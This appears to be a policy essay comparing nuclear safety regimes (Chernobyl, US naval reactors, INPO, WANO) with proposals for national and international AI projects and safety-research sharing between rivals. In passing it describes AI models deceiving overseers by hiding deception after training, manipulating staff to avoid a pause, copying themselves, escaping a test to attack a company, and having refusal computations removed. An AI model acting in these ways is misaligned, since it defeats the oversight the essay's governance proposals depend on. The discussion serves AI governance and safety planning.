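On 26 April 1986 the crew was testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could keep the cooling pumps running after a power cut. The reactor's power fell unexpectedly, and the operators could bring it back to only 200 megawatts of heat, not the planned 700. By then they had raised almost all the rods. An operator pressed the shutdown button at 1:23:40, and alarms signalled a rapid rise in power three seconds later, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. Engineers still disagree about whether the rods started the surge or added to one that had begun when the pumps slowed and more water boiled.

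At an IAEA meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed an improbable series of violations by the operators and didn't mention the flaw in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and based their first report on it. But when foreign analysts used the Soviet data to simulate the accident, some couldn't reproduce the surge, so they looked for a missing cause and proposed the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. In about a year, outsiders with incomplete data had identified a danger that Soviet insiders already knew about. It helped that they knew a reactor had exploded, but the case still shows how much outside analysts can contribute once they get the data.

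INSAG-7 withdrew several accusations against the crew. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts or using all eight pumps, and the chief engineer had authorized switching off the emergency cooling system. But the advisers still considered critical actions of the operators "most ill judged". The crew had let the reactivity margin fall below the limit and changed the test plan on the spot. Dyatlov, who had supervised the test and had an obvious interest in blaming the design, also disputed parts of the revised account in a 1995 article in Nuclear Engineering International.

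### Secrecy, design and regulation

The reactor's design was the most direct cause of the accident. It violated the Soviet Union's own safety standards, and Shteynberg's commission thought the changes proposed after the 1983 tests, including better rods, might have prevented the accident. Those changes might not have been enough, because the IAEA's advisers concluded that the crew had placed the rods where they would have compromised an emergency shutdown even without the design flaw. Still, the engineers knew how to make the reactor safer. They announced the main improvements within a month and a half of the accident, and later installed an emergency shutdown system that took 2.5 seconds instead of 18.

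Weak regulation allowed the flawed design to stay in use. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator belonged to the same ministry as the reactor's designers. The safety documents for Chernobyl's Unit 4 were supposed to list every departure from the rules, but they listed none, and the authorities approved them anyway. The IAEA's advisers thought that a proper independent review would surely have discovered the flaws.

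Secrecy kept the crew from knowing what a low margin did to the emergency shutdown. If they had known, they might have stopped the test and prevented the accident, although they had already broken one rule about the margin and were under pressure to finish. Secrecy also kept people outside the programme from demanding the repairs that insiders had proposed.

Part of the problem was a division between two bureaucracies. In a review of Sonja Schmid's book *Producing Power*, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that reactor designers came from the secretive nuclear weapons complex and plant operators from the energy ministry, and that the two groups had different habits and concerns. The country kept building RBMKs while proposals for safer rods were pending. As with American nuclear weapons, though, safety fell behind capability mainly because officials cared more about output.

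### How the US Navy runs its reactors

Hyman Rickover founded the US Navy's reactor programme in 1948 and led it for more than 33 years. The first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. The programme keeps the details of its reactors secret, but one organization is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal. Shteynberg's commission complained that nobody in the Soviet Union bore full responsibility for a plant's safety.

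Engineers at the programme's headquarters make all major technical decisions, and their representatives work in the laboratories and shipyards. The programme's director, Admiral William Houston (2025), told a Senate subcommittee that he directly supervises the laboratories. Directors normally serve eight years and answer to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, so a shipyard that is behind schedule can't easily get a safety rule waived.

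Rickover wanted operators to understand why a procedure existed as well as how to follow it. Future Navy operators spend 24 weeks studying subjects such as reactor physics and another 24 training largely on a working reactor. They must qualify again when they join a ship. Chernobyl's crew had a rule about the margin but not the most important reason for it.

US Navy ships must report reactor faults to headquarters, which can then warn the rest of the fleet. Rickover also had commanding officers write to him personally about problems. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which compared NASA's safety practices with the Navy's in 2003, reported that the reactor programme encouraged people to report bad news and voice minority opinions. If nobody objected to a proposal, managers had to look for its weaknesses themselves.

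Several groups check the Navy's nuclear work. According to *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), each shipyard has auditors who are independent of its radiation-control staff, and headquarters also sends inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants, reviews new naval reactor designs but cannot license them. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found no significant deficiencies at the programme's land-based reactor sites.

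The Navy's reactors were also easier to control. In a pressurized-water reactor, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so losing water tends to stop the chain reaction. But how a navy ran its reactors evidently mattered too, because the Soviet navy used mostly the same type and had a much worse record. In August 1985, for example, a mistake while refuelling a submarine near Vladivostok caused an explosion that killed ten people.

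American commanders also had strong reasons to care about safety. Sailors live close to the reactor, and a submarine may need the reactor's power to surface. More than 150 foreign ports accept the Navy's nuclear ships, and many of them could turn those ships away after a serious accident.

### What outsiders can and can't check

By December 2024, the US Navy's nuclear ships had travelled 177 million miles and its reactors had operated for more than 7,600 reactor-years, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025). If no serious reactor accident happened in that time, the 3/*n* rule from the previous section puts the true rate, with 95% confidence, below about one in 2,500 reactor-years. A rate at that limit would mean about one accident every 26 years across the 97 reactors the Navy had in 2024. This impressive record therefore can't prove that accidents are extremely rare.

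A good safety record can also make insiders overconfident. A Soviet expert quoted by Shteynberg's commission wrote that years of accident-free operation of military reactors had convinced the designers that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety.

The Navy's description of its mileage as "safely steamed" also needs qualifying, because a reactor can endanger its crew even when it shuts down safely. The nuclear submarines *Thresher* and *Scorpion* sank in 1963 and 1968, killing 228 people in all. The Navy doesn't count these as reactor accidents, but its inquiry into *Thresher* concluded that flooding had probably caused electrical faults and shut down the reactor, leaving the submarine without enough power to reach the surface.

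Outsiders can check whether radioactivity has escaped more easily than they can check other aspects of the Navy's reactor safety. Mueller and colleagues report that the Navy tested more than 1,300 samples of harbour sediment in 2025 and detected no cobalt-60, the main radioactive substance of concern in the ships' cooling water. Monitoring by several states and surveys by the Environmental Protection Agency agree with the Navy's results, though the agency's latest survey reports date from 2005.

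Clean sediment doesn't show how often a reactor came close to an accident. Finding that out would require the fault reports, which the public can't see. The best evidence that the programme circulates warnings well comes from the programme itself and from the few outsiders it has admitted.

### The exchange of experience after two accidents

American power companies had trouble circulating warnings even without state secrecy. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they recovered in time. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send clearer instructions to plants with similar reactors. The instructions didn't reach Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a valve stuck open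 there, operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

Later that year the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had been the first commander of *Nautilus*. Some of the Navy's methods therefore reached civilian plants through people who had worked in the secret programme. INPO collects reports of faults, sends the lessons to every American plant and inspects plants with help from experienced staff from other plants. It keeps its findings confidential so that operators will speak frankly, but company leaders learn one another's ratings, which puts pressure on the worst performers.

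Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American plants fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The decline can't be attributed to INPO alone, because the government regulator also became stricter.

The lessons of Three Mile Island were public, but the IAEA's director general wrote in INSAG-7 that the Soviet Union had failed to act on them. Publishing them therefore did little to improve Soviet reactor safety.

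After Chernobyl, plant operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) at a meeting in Moscow in May 1989. Its members exchange reports of faults and inspect one another's plants. In the early years, staff from Soviet-designed and Western plants exchanged visits. Operators could explain how a valve had failed without revealing anything about weapons, and they all had an interest in preventing another Chernobyl, which would damage public support for nuclear power everywhere.

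WANO can't force its members to act on risks they know about. TEPCO, which owned Japan's Fukushima plant, was a member. In 2008 its own engineers estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but the company hadn't built adequate defences when a tsunami of roughly that height struck in 2011. WANO then decided to inspect plants every four years instead of every six.

### Circulation inside and correction from outside

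A secret programme can be safe if warnings reach all the insiders who need them and managers act on them. Correction from outside matters most when they don't. The two don't always go together:

| Programme | Do warnings reach the staff who need them? | Can outsiders correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet RBMK reactors before 1986 | Often not | Hardly at all |
| US naval reactors | Apparently yes | Partly, through Congress and cleared reviewers |
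| US power plants before 1979 | Not reliably | Yes, through a regulator, courts and the press |
| US power plants with INPO | More reliably | Yes |

A nationalized AI project could copy the Navy's central technical authority, training and fault reports, but it would then have to relax compartmentalization for safety information. Suppose one team discovers that training a model not to deceive people has taught it to hide its deception better. The safety measure would be making the danger worse, as the RBMK's rods did, and every team using the method would need to know at once. If the project managed this well, *i*, the output of its insiders, might fall very little.

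Foreign researchers would still gain almost nothing. The Navy has shared its reactor technology with very few countries, beginning with Britain, which bought a submarine reactor after signing a 1958 agreement with the United States. A similar AI project might protect its own models well while *o*, the output of everyone outside it, collapsed. WANO's example suggests that governments could allow fault reports to be exchanged without disclosing designs, though WANO deals with reactors whose general workings were already public.

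The Navy's approach may also be harder to apply to AI. Scientists understood the basic theory of reactors before *Nautilus* sailed, and the Navy has used a small number of designs for decades. AI companies release new models several times a year and can't fully explain how any of them work. Insiders are therefore more likely to miss something important, and they get only a few months of experience with each model before the next one replaces it.

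## Proposals for a national project that shares safety research

The US Navy's reactor programme has apparently kept its own reactors safe while sharing very little with others. Several researchers have proposed government-controlled AI projects that would share more. Their proposals differ in who could use the models, what the project would publish and who could object to its decisions. A government would need a reason to start such a project, and some of the best reasons concern safety.

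### The safety case for nationalization

American AI companies compete with one another as well as with China. A company that stops work to fix a safety problem may lose customers, investors and staff to a competitor that doesn't. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing, and no domestic competitor could gain an advantage by ignoring it.

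Merging the American companies might give them more time to pause. Suppose the best American company is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and four months ahead of the nearest Chinese one. If it pauses for two months, it falls behind its American competitor. If the American companies merged, the new project could pause for two months and still be two months ahead of the Chinese company.

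That advantage would shrink if the takeover made other countries race faster. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that other governments might see an American national project as a threat and respond by cutting corners on safety or threatening conflict. The project's leaders might also misjudge their rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed that project's lack of caution on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. She wants a separate body to track foreign AI because the people building the American system would have a motive to exaggerate the competition. Congress could slow the domestic race without a takeover by making every company pause at the same thresholds.

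A merged project could pool safety staff and unpublished findings. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic could read about each other's failed experiments and avoid repeating them. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each research agenda its own team to keep everyone from settling on one approach too early. The teams would meet regularly to compare results.

But those teams would share an employer, and the project would lose outside critics. Amazon's researchers, not Anthropic's, reported the Fable 5 jailbreak. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing experts for the project's board from METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI. That would give their staff real authority but leave fewer people able to judge the project independently. Belfield adds that secrecy can deprive governments of basic fact-checking. He cites the "missile gap", a Cold War panic in which Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was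 ahead.

A government could also protect a model's parameters from theft better than a company can. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organization. Level three would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a determined state would require higher levels. In 2024 no AI company had reached level three.

Reaching those higher security levels would hurt international research even if the companies stayed private. Belfield expects citizenship requirements, work in windowless rooms and official approval for trips to scientific conferences. He thinks such rules would severely affect recruitment and slow research. The government can help the companies with security without owning them. But a private American employer generally can't turn away noncitizens unless the government requires it, and a takeover could make that exclusion routine.

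The remaining argument is that a national project could fund safety work that has few paying customers, such as methods for checking whether countries are obeying an AI treaty. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants tests of whether a model could guide an amateur through designing and releasing a biological weapon, which she expects to be costly. But a government could pay universities and companies for this work without taking them over. Government ownership doesn't guarantee funding either, as Sandia's engineers learned when the military put off repairs to its bombs.

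These benefits would come with a dangerous concentration of power. Belfield warns that a government could misuse a national project to undermine democracy. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an emergency plan in case a group inside the project tries to seize power, but her study doesn't cover the wider problem. Supporters can fairly reply that a handful of executives already have much of this power and, unlike a president, can't be voted out. But voters would struggle to judge how a president was using a classified project.

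Of the four arguments, only the one about racing seems to require a merger, and a law that bound every company might have much of the same effect. The case for nationalization is therefore strongest if Congress can't pass or enforce such a law and the country's lead over foreign rivals is long enough to use for safety.

Belfield compares a national project with private companies and with a joint project of the United States and its allies. He ranks the three on seven criteria, with 1 as the best:

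| Criterion | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Careful about safety | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Avoids conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If all seven criteria mattered equally, the allied project would come first, with ranks adding up to 10, and national and private projects would tie at 16. But the ranks are one researcher's judgments and don't show how large the differences are. An allied project would also help only if the allies could agree to build it.

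### An American project with seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AI development. She interviewed experts on AI safety and governance, and proposes seven features that would make a centralized project less dangerous:

- Technical teams report dangerous abilities quickly, and staff can dissent without retaliation.
- The project has rules for pausing work in an emergency.
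- A board of civilian experts approves the riskiest steps.
- Internal auditors check safety practices, and a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe.
- A separate division tracks foreign progress and plans for crises.
- Another team develops ways to verify international agreements.
- The project limits how far AI systems can take over its research.

Under the pause rules, even a junior engineer who thought a model was becoming dangerous during training could have the run stopped at once, whereas Sandia's engineers had no comparable way to take an unsafe bomb off an aircraft. The engineer would go through a designated colleague who had no contact with the model, so the model couldn't manipulate that colleague. The engineer might have to justify the pause to the auditors and risk team within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make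 the final decision.

Staff with less urgent concerns could take them to a panel with technical expertise, as employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. A representative could speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous. The panel would have to try to resolve the dispute, and the employee could appeal.

Congress would give the board legal authority to block the project from training a larger model or using it internally. Before each major step, the technical teams would present a safety case, an argument with evidence that the step was acceptably safe. They could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved. One model for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. That body can only make recommendations, while the AI board's decisions would be binding.

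These rules would be hard to keep. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so following the rules would probably mean stopping development. A president determined to win a race could appoint board members willing to accept weaker evidence. The limit on automated research would come under the same pressure. If AI systems made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing the work, and officials might prefer to review less of it.

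Foreign researchers could join only the project's verification team. That team could work outside the secret core, perhaps at Sandia, with less strict clearances and foreign partners such as Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in 1988, when they jointly tested ways of measuring nuclear explosions from their seismic waves. Under this arrangement, a researcher in Toronto could help develop treaty checks but would have no right to examine the project's models.

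The seven features include no plan for publishing safety research. If the Defense Department's inspector general oversaw the project, the public could read regular reports on it, with any material that might endanger national security removed. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that if the project paused because of a serious danger, the government should tell China and, ideally, provide evidence that China could verify. The warning would be valuable, but it would go to a government first, and only in an emergency.

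### A project with American allies

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, leading Western companies and democratic allies, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and members of the EU. As a pilot, the partners would train one frontier model on a shared computing cluster. If that went well, they would build larger clusters. Eventually the project might get most or all of the best chips first, and companies that stayed outside could train only smaller models.

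The closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who helped pay for it and got different levels of access in return. The United States would likewise keep control of the AI project. Allies would probably have no vote, but American officials would consult them and they could withdraw. Allies would also have some leverage because the project would depend on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. An allied government could use that leverage to demand more safety testing, but a foreign scientist would have to persuade their own government to object.

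Allied countries could send the model questions over the internet, or licensed companies and public bodies in each country could hold its parameters. The second arrangement would help safety researchers more, because a licensed laboratory in Toronto, for example, could then study the model's internal computations. But inspectors would watch for retraining that gave the model dangerous abilities. Unless the rules made an exception, the inspectors could stop safety researchers from deliberately training a model to misbehave in order to study it.

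Belfield expects an allied project to be more open than the Manhattan Project, because several parliaments would debate its cost and the partners would insist on information. The project could also share some information with rivals, for example by sending China edited test results or telling it when a large training run would take place. Belfield considers the risk of theft too high for China to join.

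He wrote the proposal in September 2024 and assumed that progress would keep depending on ever more computing power. If new training methods needed far less of it, a project that controlled the best chips would no longer control frontier AI development.

### A project without the United States or China

Belfield mentions that allies shut out of an American project might build their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) recommends such a project whether or not the United States shuts anyone out. The memo, hosted by Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls for a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and resources but too little computing power to compete alone. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%.

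Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff, and share the benefits. They could regularly exchange research findings, and other countries might join as research partners. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. The memo assumes licensing for illustration. It also predicts that the partners would protect some of their methods as trade secrets, so outsiders might still learn little about how the models work.

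The governance plan gives member states oversight and lets appointed managers act quickly. Abecassis and colleagues don't specify how a member could block an unsafe training run, or how a researcher could appeal a decision. They want to avoid the need for consensus that has delayed other international projects, but a safety objection is often a request to go slower. A founding treaty could fill both gaps by including the staff pause and binding board from Hastings-Woodhouse.

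The partnership would give safety researchers a large employer outside both Washington and Beijing. Abecassis and colleagues argue that disagreements between members would also make it harder for members to keep the technology entirely to themselves. Another frontier developer might add to the race, but they argue that the partnership would concentrate on trustworthy AI and that other developers would have to behave more responsibly to compete for talent.

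The partnership might not be able to keep up. The memo projects that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, and values the relevant EU commitments at more than €20 billion. But frontier developers keep building new clusters, and most of the chips would still come from American companies, so the US government could cut off the supply. By the memo's count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers have ties outside the United States and China, but that includes foreigners who already work in America and may not want to return to the country where they were born.

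| Design | Who has access? | What does it share? | Who can object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American project with safety features | Cleared insiders, with foreign partners in verification | Audit reports without secrets, and a warning to China after a serious pause | Technical staff and the board |
| American project with allies | Participating countries and companies | Information among partners, and edited test results for rivals | Allies and companies, by complaining or leaving |
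| Partnership of bridge powers | Members, and perhaps research partners | Findings among members, and possibly open models | Member states, by a procedure still to be decided |

A researcher in Toronto would do best under the third design, if Canada joined and the project reached the frontier. Because a researcher in Beijing would stay outside all three, much depends for them on which safety research governments are willing to share with a rival.

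### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer a way to decide. There is a lot at stake, because researchers in China have been the most frequent foreign coauthors of American AI safety researchers since 2017. For any proposed area of cooperation, the paper considers four risks:

- The work may advance the most capable AI anywhere. Training with human feedback, for example, makes models both better behaved and more useful.
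- It may help the rival more than the country that shares it.
- It may reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in national computer networks.
- It may give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas for these risks: verification mechanisms, shared protocols, shared infrastructure and evaluations. They judge cooperation less challenging in the first two, but don't advise rivals to avoid it in the others.

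Verification mechanisms check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used. They carry less risk because they can confirm a claim without revealing much else. An investigator might ask what data a developer used to train a model, while a verifier only checks the developer's claim to have used a particular dataset. The Open Skies Treaty limited disclosure in a similar way by letting countries fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

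Verification still has dangers. An inspector in a data centre could learn about its security systems, and a country that helped design a verification mechanism could build a secret way to cheat into it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these mechanisms openly and paying people to find flaws in them.

Shared protocols are agreed procedures and best practices, mostly based on what both sides already know, so they're unlikely to make either side's models more capable. The main danger is political, because countries often promote standards that favour their own companies.

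Infrastructure is riskier to share because researchers can use the same computers to make a model safer or more dangerous. Software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect, is less risky. Evaluations can reveal how to get better performance from a model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tests, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products.

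Dangerous-capability tests are evaluations, so much of this judgment applies to them. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a test of hacking ability may require sensitive knowledge, and that a precise score can guide someone who is trying to build a dangerous model. They see less risk in research on how to make tests reliable. Rivals could tell each other about errors like those the international network found in its joint exercises, such as a task that referred to a missing file.

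Bucknall and colleagues don't assess interpretability, but their four risks suggest treating interpretability research on open-weight models differently from research on secret ones. Rivals can already download an open-weight model, so sharing methods tested on it reveals no secret parameters. The methods could still help developers improve their models, and someone who knows which computations make a model refuse a request may be able to remove those computations. Joint work on an unreleased model would be much riskier because it might expose the model's parameters.

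Bucknall and colleagues discuss common incident standards, which they class as protocols. Countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to report, and who should receive which details. They would need to judge separately whether each report is safe to share. A warning that an AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a real company would help other developers and reveal little about how to build the agent. A full description of a working jailbreak would help attackers until developers fixed the flaw. Countries could therefore send a short warning immediately and the technical details later.

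| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk | Basis for the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Making tests reliable | Methods for drawing out dangerous abilities | Bucknall and colleagues |
| Incident standards | Shared definitions and reporting rules | Detailed rules about national security | Bucknall and colleagues |
| Interpretability | Methods tested on open-weight models | Access to secret parameters | Extension of their four risks |
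| Incident reports | Quick warnings about what happened | Instructions for an attack that still works | Extension of their four risks |

Sharing only the safest subjects would not prevent a relative slowdown. In the original invented example, outsiders kept 40% of their output. Suppose they now keep 95% on subjects the project shares and 40% on everything else. If *s* is the share of outside safety research on those subjects,

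*o* = 0.95*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*)

If a third of the work is on shared subjects, *o* rises to about 0.58, and safety research as a whole keeps about 77% of its output instead of 67.5%. For safety research to match the 89.5% that capabilities research keeps, outsiders need an *o* of 0.84, which requires *s*, the share of work on shared subjects, to be 80%. Cooperation on verification and protocols alone would probably cover much less than 80%, because so much safety research involves testing and studying models.

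### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI. It would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

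ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. The White House used "SI", for super intelligence, because President Trump dislikes the term AI, while Beijing used "AI". Both promised to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage mentions joint research, shared tests or access to models, and neither defines an incident. Without a definition, one government might expect a warning about an event that the other doesn't think it has to report.

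The dialogue has not led to any published safety research or testing agreement, and neither government seems to have reported using the incident channel. The two governments' leaders reached a more specific agreement earlier, in November 2024, that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

Unofficial talks have produced more for researchers to use. China Focus describes a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing that began in 2019 and has met twelve times. The dialogue published a glossary of American and Chinese definitions of AI terms in 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Private foundations fund these talks, which helps explain why they survived several diplomatic crises. In a separate series of meetings, scientists from both countries agreed in March 2024 on five "red lines"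 that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval.

A national project could weaken these talks even if both governments allowed them to continue. The participants are useful because they know the field and can speak fairly freely. If the leading American scientists worked on classified models, they would need permission to discuss their most important findings. According to China Focus, Western researchers already have a similar problem with some Chinese participants, because they can't always tell an independent opinion from an official one.

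### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior British MPs that countries must agree to keep humans in control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

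The Compact is still a proposal, with no agreed text or signatories. Its incident reports would fit well with the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues favour. Its independent checks could help foreign safety researchers more, but only if governments agreed on who counts as independent and what the checkers may examine. An American project could satisfy loose wording with its own auditors, while stricter wording might require access for a foreign body such as AISI, whose access the White House interrupted in September.

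In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they might also sign a general statement about human control of AI. Letting foreigners inspect a state-owned frontier model would be a much larger concession.

Britain also plans to seek this international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the negotiations take a long time, AISI will still depend on whatever access American companies or the American government choose to give it.
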